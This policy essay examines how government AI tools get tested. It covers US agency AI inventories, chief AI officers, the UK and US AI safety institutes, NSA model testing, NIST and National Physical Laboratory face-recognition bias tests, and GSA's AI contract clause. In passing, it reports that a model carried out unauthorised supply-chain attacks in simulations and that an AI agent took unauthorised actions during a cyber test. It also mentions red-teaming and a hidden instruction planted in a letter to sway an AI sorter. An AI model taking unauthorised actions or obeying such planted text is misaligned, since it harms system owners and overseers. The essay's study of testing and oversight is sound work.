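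Agencies deleted safeguard information from some entries. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard details it had filled in. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted all of its safeguard fields, which had read "in-progress". OMB exempts pilots only if they are limited in scale and duration, and it still expects agencies to apply the safeguards where practicable.

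The July inventory also corrected January's, in which ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The update gave a start date of June 2025, so officers had been using the tool for more than a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology nonetheless called the new entry a good disclosure because it named the vendor, the risks and the precautions. An airport security tool called Answer Engine was the only use moved up to high-impact.

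The rules coincided with withdrawals. Between January and July, Homeland Security retired four uses, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. ICE also retired a tool that had screened job applicants' CVs since January. Together with the changes at Labor and Veterans Affairs, this is the best evidence for the departmental model, because an officer outside the department would have struggled to get an immigration agency to drop a tool it had used for seven years.

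The deadline may not have caused all of these withdrawals. The department's inventory gave no reason for retiring the Hurricane Score, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped. Offices also drop software for other reasons, such as cost. Still, someone had to decide whether each tool was worth the paperwork, and some evidently weren't. That review was useful even if nobody tested the tools.

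### Whether a completed field means a completed test

At Veterans Affairs, nine fields for each of 90 uses make 810 entries, all written by the office that uses the AI. An entry such as "testing completed" could mean a trial on 400 well-chosen records or an afternoon watching the vendor's demonstration. The independent reviewer should notice the difference but may have only the assessment to rely on.

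Auditors have found that agencies often don't check basic facts in their AI inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of cybersecurity tools at Homeland Security, found that the department did not verify whether it had described each use correctly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the Internal Revenue Service, recommended a comprehensive quality check for inventory entries and a plan to fill gaps in AI skills, and the agency agreed to both. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory until March 2026. Officials could not work out why, because the responsible staff had changed and left few documents. FedScoop's April survey listed the Small Business Administration among agencies that had identified no high-impact uses, but its inspector general later reported that it had no process for finding them.

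NASA's inventory suggests the opposite. Its fields contradicted what the agency's spokesperson said and showed that the review was unfinished, so whoever filled them in was apparently trying to be accurate. Homeland Security's "in-progress" entries were also honest, and they gave critics something to ask about. An agency has little reason to invent a gap, so a field that reports one is fairly good evidence, and much stronger evidence than a field that reports success.

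An inspector could check the successful entries without repeating every test, for example by picking 20 of the 90 uses at Veterans Affairs at random and asking to see the test results. If all 20 had sound tests, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 11 of the 90 lacked one. If three of the 20 files held only a vendor's brochure, the department probably had a dozen or more such cases. The inspector would need the skill to judge a test, and shouldn't work for the official whose paperwork they review.

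### Promoting AI and checking it

That official is usually the chief AI officer, who is supposed to promote AI as well as control it. A White House fact sheet on the 2025 memo, quoted by MeriTalk, describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The memo itself asks them to "champion" their agency's AI goals. The Trump administration made the advocacy more prominent, but the 2024 memo had already given one person both jobs.

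There are good reasons for one officer to both promote AI and inspect it. Project teams will show unfinished work to someone who wants them to succeed, but may hide it from an inspector. An officer who hears about an AI letter sorter in its first month, for example, can ask for faxed letters to be included in the test while that is still easy to do. Advocates also suffer when a tool fails in public, so a sensible one will want to find the faults first. If the roles were separate, the advocate might treat safety as someone else's responsibility, and the inspector might refuse everything to protect their career.

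These reasons are strongest when the officer has only a mild interest in the launch, and weak in the week before a launch that the officer has promised to the minister or when OMB is counting how many tools each department has adopted. The officer also controls nearly every way to avoid a test. The officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, organises the independent review, certifies the pilots that can skip the safeguards and signs the waivers. At Los Alamos, the independent review was waived.

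There is little direct evidence that officers have misused these powers. Most of the uses relabelled in 2026 were downgraded, which could mean that officers were protecting projects or, as the personnel office believes, that agencies had been overcautious at first. To find out which, someone outside the officer's chain of command would have to review a sample of the downgraded uses. The Small Business Administration's inspector general reviewed one such case and disagreed with the managers.

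A department's main advantage is its power to stop a use of AI, which some agencies have put in writing. The chief AI officer at Veterans Affairs can suspend or end any use that fails to meet the minimum safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025). The officer should keep that power, because an evaluator who has to persuade a distant committee will usually be too late, but someone else could do the testing. The National Archives plans to require technical and cybersecurity teams to validate each high-impact system independently before a designated senior official accepts the risk in writing. If those teams test the system on real records and report to the deputy head of the agency, the chief AI officer can promote the project without also evaluating it. The officer should also need a second official's signature to waive the review.

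Such a separation takes staff. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers are career officials with technical teams, while others are acting or also hold an unrelated job. Homeland Security could staff a separate group of evaluators. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its waiver procedures when it published its compliance plan. An agency that small may employ only one person who understands how to test AI, and that person will do both jobs whatever the memo requires.

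## AI safety institutes and national test laboratories

An agency whose only AI tester also promotes AI could borrow testers from an AI safety institute, which does little besides testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). It tests leading AI systems before their public release, access that no benefits office could negotiate. Its staff don't sell AI and have no launch date to meet. Governments that want skilled, independent evaluators could reasonably ask whether these staff could also test departments' AI.

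AI safety institutes have so far mostly tested models, but a department needs someone to test the system built on the model and how well it does the task staff give it. National measurement laboratories have come closer to doing that, most clearly in their tests of the face recognition software that police use.

### How an institute tests a model

Developers take part voluntarily, so an institute must first negotiate an access agreement covering which version of a model it gets, for how long and what it may publish. Institutes also make agreements with firms that build tests, as the American centre did with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product of that agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem.

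The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Each question concerns knowledge that someone could use for good or harm, such as a procedure that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, then tested about 30 leading models. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about two thirds. Even when a model identified a question as risky, it usually answered anyway.

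Institutes test models to estimate "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what they already know. Red-teamers also try to get past the model's safeguards. The results go to policymakers and to the developer, which can fix faults before release, and some are made public. The UK institute's first public overview, in December 2025, covered two years of tests on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

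Good tests of this kind are expensive. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's skill at cyberattacks, and that anyone reading a result should know how much computing power the testers used (briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

### What a chemistry score tells a benefits office

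If a benefits office sorts its letters with a model that scored 67 per cent on DualChem, the score doesn't show whether the model can recognise an eviction notice. The office can't even tell whether the score is good or bad, because a model that can answer more chemistry questions is more useful to a pharmacist but also more dangerous if misused.

An institute also tries to find out how much a model can do when skilled people push it as hard as they can, whereas the office needs to know what the model does in routine use, at the first attempt, for a fraction of a penny per letter. A model may have abilities that the contractor's short instruction never brings out. The UK government acknowledges this limit and describes the institute's results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

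A few of the safety institutes' results matter to departments. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. A department that lets an AI agent write or update its software should read that finding closely. The finding is much less of a concern where the same model sorts letters and can only return a score.

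The institute's methods are more useful to a department than its results. Red-teamers are used to thinking about people who try to trick a model, such as a claimant who writes "treat this letter as urgent" in tiny print at the foot of a page. The institute has also released a free tool, optstop, which continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The benefits office could do the same in its own test. It has 360 letters in other languages and only 40 in Somali, so it would stop adding to the larger group and have its caseworkers spend their time on Somali letters.

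Sharing such methods should be easy in Britain, because the institute and the Government Digital Service belong to the same department. But the institute's stated purpose is to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and its published work reflects that. It doesn't offer to test tools that government offices are about to launch.

An AI safety institute could also evaluate the tools that government departments use, but those tools would probably wait a long time for testing. Institutes have only a short period to test a new model before its release. A manager choosing between testing a model that might help attackers break into hospitals and testing a tool that ranks post would rightly choose the model, and would face the same choice again a few weeks later. A separate team with its own budget would avoid this problem, but it would have little in common with the rest of the institute.

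The American centre would struggle to pay for such a team. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Testing every high-impact use in the federal inventory would take about 20 evaluators, who would use up half of the centre's money if each cost $250,000 a year with overheads.

### The agreement with GSA

The American centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department.

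In March 2026 the centre agreed to help GSA with the tests for its USAi platform. GSA expected the work to include tools and guidance for evaluating advanced models, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two bodies also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST said agencies would also get tools to measure a system's performance after launch, in line with their own missions.

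This plan is sensible because the centre knows how to design a test and the agency has the letters. With a two-page checklist, the benefits office would know to include faxes, test known urgent letters separately and repeat the test after every update. This would prevent several of the worst mistakes for almost no money.

GSA and the centre do not appear to have published results from a federal workflow since. DualChem came from the centre's separate agreement with Scale of February 2025, and those two partners took 20 months to publish their first benchmark. GSA and the centre may be running tests inside USAi, but agencies can't learn from the results unless they can see them.

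Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Scale would profit from selling such tests, but the method would suit benefits letters if the office supplied the letters and the answer key. A government that buys its tests also has to check who owns the company that makes them. Meta, for example, develops its own models and bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

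### Two directors and no public reports

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of starting. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre might have to criticise, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

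In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

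Critics worry that the White House could change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of a finding the White House changed, but with the reports halted, outsiders have nothing to compare.

One reasonable argument for the move is that the centre cannot stop a company from releasing a model or make a department switch one off, so its results matter only if someone with power acts on them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer. Others argue that being close to the president could bring prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help a centre this small. If a test found something alarming outside office hours, it would also help if the director could reach the president's staff directly.

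The White House promotes American AI and has just asked the largest developers to sign a voluntary accord. A tester working for the White House would find it awkward to publish a bad result about a company that signed. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Drivers therefore don't have to wonder whether a politician softened the results.

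Britain's example suggests that whom an institute reports to may matter less than whether it publishes regularly. The AI Security Institute sits inside a ministry that also promotes AI, yet it named GPT-6 Astra when it published its finding about the model. It also published an incident report after an AI agent took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own cyber tests. If the American centre had to publish on a fixed schedule, outsiders could judge whether reporting to the White House had affected its work.

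### The NSA's classified test

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created another federal programme for testing models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has a central part in it. Officials from national security agencies design classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first outside customers get the model. Those customers are "trusted partners", firms that run critical infrastructure and want to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

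The programme is voluntary. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Reuters reports that CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu mainly objects that the order has the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no expert outside the process can catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and experienced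 staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

Secrecy has a good justification here, because a public list of cyberattack tasks would help attackers and developers could train their models on it. Liu's proposal would keep the secrecy and add a check, with some delay. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

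The order offers the benefits office almost nothing, because its officials would not see the test results and the tests do not cover letters. The officials might notice that a new model arrived a month late.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, long before it had an AI centre. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, it found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The algorithms differed widely, so a buyer could avoid much of the problem by checking the published results.

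This arrangement solves several problems with other tests. The vendor doesn't choose the photographs, rivals can see the same results, and vendors keep coming back because a good ranking helps them sell. NIST is now trying something similar with a wider range of AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

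NIST's face recognition tests still evaluate the algorithm but not the camera, the watchlist or the officer. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST that their algorithm performed well. They wanted to know how it performed in police work, so they went to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's government-owned measurement institute, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The Met paid for the work with a 2021 Home Office grant. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested three uses: live cameras that scan passers-by, searches of stored photographs after a crime, and checks that an officer makes with a phone.

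### Testing the police search tool

In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned a similar test of the software that every British police force uses to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in police custody. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results. The German company Cognitec makes the algorithm.

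The software scores each comparison, and officers see only those above a threshold. Setting the threshold involves the same tradeoff as with the sepsis alerts, so the laboratory measured both missed matches and false matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method in detail.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, whom the Met had recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers included similar numbers of Asian and Black people and somewhat more white people. Each had a custody-style portrait and several other pictures, including selfies and phone shots taken outdoors. The testers mixed the volunteers' portraits into about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. They ran 3,513 searches for people whose portrait was in the collection and 3,914 for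 people whose portrait was not.

With no threshold at all, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9 per cent. A vendor could print that figure in a brochure without lying. It covers only searches in which the right person is in the database, however. When the person isn't there, software without a threshold will still return the most similar strangers, so every search produces a false match. The laboratory therefore measured how often the software returned a stranger at each threshold:

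| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

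At a match threshold of 0.80, searches with a picture of a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a false match about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but even the low end of that range is far above the other rates. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people.

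Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match, but the share of volunteers the software found then differed between groups, at 98 per cent for Asian, 91 per cent for white and 87 per cent for Black volunteers. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like the best compromise.

A false match harms the stranger in the database, whom officers may treat as a suspect, rather than the person in the picture. Who gets returned depends heavily on whose pictures police submit. The laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 using a mix of searches based on arrest figures instead of equal groups. Black women's share of the wrong top matches fell from 37 per cent to 9 per cent, and white men's rose from 4 per cent to 29 per cent. The testers concluded that the mix of searches, which only the police know, can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

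The laboratory could not reproduce all the conditions of police work. Its photographs were mostly sharp, while security cameras often produce blurred ones. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each search has more chances to return a lookalike. The test also left out the officers who review the matches.

Still, this is much closer to technical scrutiny than anything an AI safety institute has published about a department's tool. The laboratory tested the exact version in service, on realistic cases, and had no stake in the result. Because the volunteers had agreed to further police tests, it has since run other companies' algorithms on the same photographs. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, published by Science & Technology in Policing, describes one of these tests, of an algorithm for live cameras. A national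 laboratory is well suited to a task that dozens of forces do in the same way with the same software. It would gain less from a collection of benefits letters that only one office could use.

### What police did with the results

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, 15 months before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but went back to the old one a month later. Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* explain the reversal. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, and forces complained that a once effective tactic had become of limited use.

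At 25,000 searches a month, this means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead, a loss of three quarters. Some of those leads would have been correct, and a detective on a rape case has good reason to want them. But in the laboratory, even going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every hundred correct matches. Either a large share of the leads the police lost pointed to the wrong person, or the software does much worse on real security footage than on the test photographs. Following up a few hundred of the lost leads would have shown which, and that is a test for the police rather than a laboratory.

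The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office has said that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the police setting. Judging by the laboratory's figures, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups are large.

The Home Office's main defence is that trained operators and then investigators check every match, and that police never act on the software's result alone. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. When the software lists only plausible strangers, the operator still has to reject all of them. The checks may work well, but the laboratory did not test them, so the defence relies on the Home Office's own account.

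Ministers first heard about the bias in police facial recognition in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney complained that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before publication, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. In a statement published by their national association, the APCC, the elected commissioners who oversee police forces concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

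Part of the problem was outdated software. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although 5.9 was current when the report came out, and the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory could have checked the vendor's claim in a few weeks with photographs it already had. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women and differences between ethnic groups.

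The Home Office bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, instead of upgrading its old software. As part of the competition, it ran the bidders' algorithms in its own test environment (Home Office, *Summary* (2025) of the second evaluation). The National Physical Laboratory then tested the winner. Over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the collection and returned no false matches, for all groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. These results are much better than the old software's, though perfect scores on clear photographs don't guarantee perfect scores on blurred ones. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in police work early in 2026. It now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027, more than two years after the first warning.

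Live cameras have a better record. The Met ran its own in 2024–25, using a different company's algorithm at a threshold of 0.6. According to POST, Parliament's research office, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct. The figure does not count the wanted people the cameras missed, and thresholds for different algorithms are not comparable. But it suggests that police can use this technology with few false alarms when they choose the threshold carefully.

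The National Physical Laboratory had access, skill and independence, but no say over the threshold. The Home Office, which provides the search tool to the police, decided when to publish the results. In November 2026 the government announced that it would change part of this. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice, compulsory independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog could not object to a force's threshold without knowing it, and the police have so far not disclosed the thresholds they use.

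## Procurement offices

Companies bidding for the Home Office's face-search contract had a strong reason to cooperate when it tested their software. A vendor is under much less pressure to cooperate once every police force uses its software.

Evaluators in the office that writes the contracts could press vendors on every large purchase. A contract can also grant access that regulators lack. Under the EU's AI Act, a body that protects fundamental rights can ask for a test only if the documents are not enough to tell whether a system broke the law. A benefits office, by contrast, can write into its contract the right to run its own letters through the vendor's live product every Friday. If it leaves that right out, it may end up like the American disaster officials who could not share a tool's output because nobody had secured the rights when they signed.

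### Information, a right to test, or a condition of payment

At a minimum, a contract can require the vendor to hand over information, such as its own test results or a warning before each new version. The buyer still relies on the vendor's own reports, but a vendor that lies in them risks a lawsuit. A contract can also give the buyer the right to run its own tests, though this right places little burden on the vendor until somebody uses it, and it may go unused for years. The strongest version makes payment depend on passing a test. Somebody then has to run the test, because the vendor will press for it in order to get paid.

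Setting a payment test takes some arithmetic. Suppose the benefits office will pay for its letter sorter only if it catches at least 180 of 200 letters that caseworkers know to be urgent. A sorter that catches 95 per cent of urgent letters in the long run will pass almost every time, and one that catches 85 per cent will pass about three times in a hundred. But a sorter that catches 90 per cent will pass only slightly more than half the time, so a vendor that delivered the 90 per cent it promised could easily go unpaid because of an unlucky sample.

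The office can tell bidders to aim well above the required accuracy, or let a vendor that fails try again on new letters. Allowing a second attempt raises the 85 per cent sorter's chance of passing to about 5 per cent, which is probably acceptable to avoid punishing honest vendors.

Testing at this stage also saves work. Every bidder's product can sort the same 400 letters, so the two caseworkers need about 33 hours each to mark them, however many companies bid.

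### The GSA clause from March to October

In 2026 the US General Services Administration wrote a standard clause for federal contracts that involve language models. The clause covers information and a right to test, but apparently not payment.

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. GSA then postponed the clause and gave companies until 3 April to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A second draft followed on 17 June and drew more than 75 comments.

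GSA released the final text of its AI acquisition policy at the end of September, and the policy took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its own regulations. Contracting officers, who can sign and change contracts, may therefore use it before the formal rulemaking takes place.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
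|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Duty to make factual answers accurate | "Commercial efforts" | Absolute | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties only for those that handle government data |
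| Government may suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | No limit | A limit set in each contract | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

The final scope would cover the letter sorter whether the office bought it from a developer or a contractor. It is also usefully wider than the June version. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists document and productivity tools among the products covered, and vendors quietly add AI to these tools most often.

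The clause is less useful for AI that arrives in an update. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software firms, asked GSA what would happen if a company added a language model to a product after signing and customers came to rely on it. Under the final version, a contracting officer may add the clause to an existing contract, but has to notice the new feature first and would usually need the vendor's agreement. The benefits office's eight-year-old correspondence system, with its new "sort by priority" button, could easily remain uncovered by the clause.

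### Time to try the replacement

"Reasonable efforts" is a standard phrase in commercial contracts. A company that owes reasonable efforts must make a proper attempt, but it normally doesn't break the contract if that attempt fails.

The final clause applies this standard to a buyer's access to new models. Before a contractor replaces or withdraws a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy the idea but warns them not to treat it as a guarantee. Where another company controls the model, the contractor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it exists.

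AI vendors can retire models at short notice. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would withdraw one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later.

An office that has kept its 400 letters and their correct scores could test an update within 15 days. The run takes minutes, and an evaluator would need a day or two to read the letters whose scores had changed. An office starting from nothing would first need permission to use old letters and then 66 hours of caseworkers' time to mark them, and the old model might no longer be available by the time they finished. Vendors also choose their own version numbers, so an update labelled minor can still move the Somali letters to the bottom of the pile, and the office would have half as long to detect it.

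The notice may also not reach anyone who can act on it. Contract notices go to the contracting officer, who may manage dozens of contracts and has no reason to know that the benefits office keeps a set of test letters. The contract should name the evaluator as a second recipient.

### The right to run automated tests

The most valuable part of the clause is the government's right to run automated assessments of the language model. These assessments may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses, such as whether the model misses eviction notices.

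The March draft let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", at any time and with its own benchmarks. Zava reports that the final clause still covers the deployed system, so the office could test the contractor's instruction and scoring code along with the model.

Contractors' duty to support testing has weakened since March, when they had to supply the tools and interfaces for running automated tests. They now only have to make "best efforts" to do so. Lawyers usually take that phrase to demand more than reasonable efforts, though courts don't always see much difference. An office would be wise to try running these tests during a pilot, before it depends on the product.

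The clause reserves these rights for "the Government" without making any particular office responsible for using them. GSA's USAi team runs standard tests on models but doesn't have the benefits office's letters. The national centre that tests advanced models has a small budget and more urgent work. The benefits office has the letters but may not employ anyone who can connect them to a testing interface. So quite possibly no office will test the sorter, even though the government has a broad right to do so.

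The March draft also allowed the government to keep its test questions and methods secret. The June draft made an exception when an agency used the results to end a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that a firm would learn how the government judged its product only when it was about to lose the contract. It asked for a fixed, high-level description of the benchmarks when the contract was signed, but accepted that the government had a reason to hide specific questions, since a developer could build a model just to pass them.

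This is a good objection, but an office could meet it. For the letter sorter, the office can tell bidders that it will test with 200 urgent letters, including handwritten and Somali ones, and that the pass mark is 180, while keeping the letters themselves secret. The March draft also helps because it classed the government's test data as government data, which contractors may not use to train their models.

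### Seven days after somebody notices

A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the product less accurate or truthful. It must describe the change and its purpose, how it was evaluated and what harm the contractor found.

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. A contractor that runs no tests on Somali letters will never identify a fault in how the sorter handles them, so it will never owe a notice. The update that cut the sorter's score on Somali letters from 32 out of 40 to 21 also raised its average, so a contractor that looked only at the average would see an improvement.

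Even if the vendor notices a fault, the sorter can do harm before the vendor has to report it. The office gets 1,000 letters each working day, and one in ten is in Somali, so the sorter would handle about 500 Somali letters in a week. If it scored 21 of every 40 correctly, it would give about 240 of them the wrong score before the notice was due. The office's own small weekly batch would probably have exposed the fault sooner, and it doesn't depend on what the vendor chooses to measure.

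The notice is still worth having because a vendor can see faults that no single customer can, for example when 30 other offices have complained. The person who receives it needs to be an evaluator who knows the office well enough to judge whether a weakened safeguard matters for sorting post.

### Switching it off

The earlier drafts let the government suspend a system until the vendor fixed performance problems. The final text removes that condition, so an agency may suspend use at any time without proving a fault. The departmental manager who hears about the Somali letters can suspend the system the same day, without waiting for lawyers to settle whether a drop from 32 to 21 is a performance problem.

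The power is also broad enough to raise other worries. The Association for Competitive Technology pointed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and argued that undisclosed tests could change with a new administration or an annoyed official. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An evaluator with a published method and a job that doesn't depend on the administration's goodwill would ease both worries better than a contracting officer free to act on a suspicion.

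### Which companies the duties reach

Sellers often build their products on another company's model, so contract duties need to cover more than the firm that signs. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company involved. The June draft sorted companies into developers, operators, integrators and service providers and gave each its own obligations. Contractors would have had to work out which role each supplier filled, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

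GSA dropped the roles, and the main contractor now passes duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. This follows an argument by Nvidia, the chipmaker, whose head of external affairs wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship".

The change makes sense for the letter sorter. If the contractor sends each letter to a developer's servers, the developer handles claimants' details and should carry duties. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer never sees a letter and would probably not count as a subcontractor. The government would still need to understand the model, though, and the company that knows most about it may have no obligations to the government.

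The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors and report a material violation within 72 hours. It can show compliance through its subcontracts, vetting records or signed statements from suppliers. A developer's signed statement is still a self-report when a contractor passes it on, so a benefits office that wants to know whether its letter sorter works should spend its time checking how the sorter handles actual letters.

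### What the companies wanted changed

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the federal government, made the most detailed objections in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It wrote that most contractors use or adapt other companies' models and can't see the training data or internal logic. The big developers don't negotiate their standard terms, and developers may not tell customers about a change until they publish release notes. A contractor could therefore break the clause through no fault of its own.

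The coalition also objected to the June draft's requirement that a model "must be truthful", because every language model sometimes makes things up. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The company called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's system (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

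GSA conceded much of this. It replaced the absolute duty of accuracy with reasonable efforts, capped the vendor's costs and removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which civil liberties groups had also disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the final terms a significant improvement, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, also welcomed them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

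The companies were right that nobody can promise a truthful language model, but the coalition itself says that a contractor can document its own part of the system, including how it instructs the model and samples its outputs. The contractor that built the letter sorter can't explain why the model ranks a letter as it does, but it can show how many eviction notices its product missed. An office that tests the whole product needs very little of the information that contractors say they can't get.

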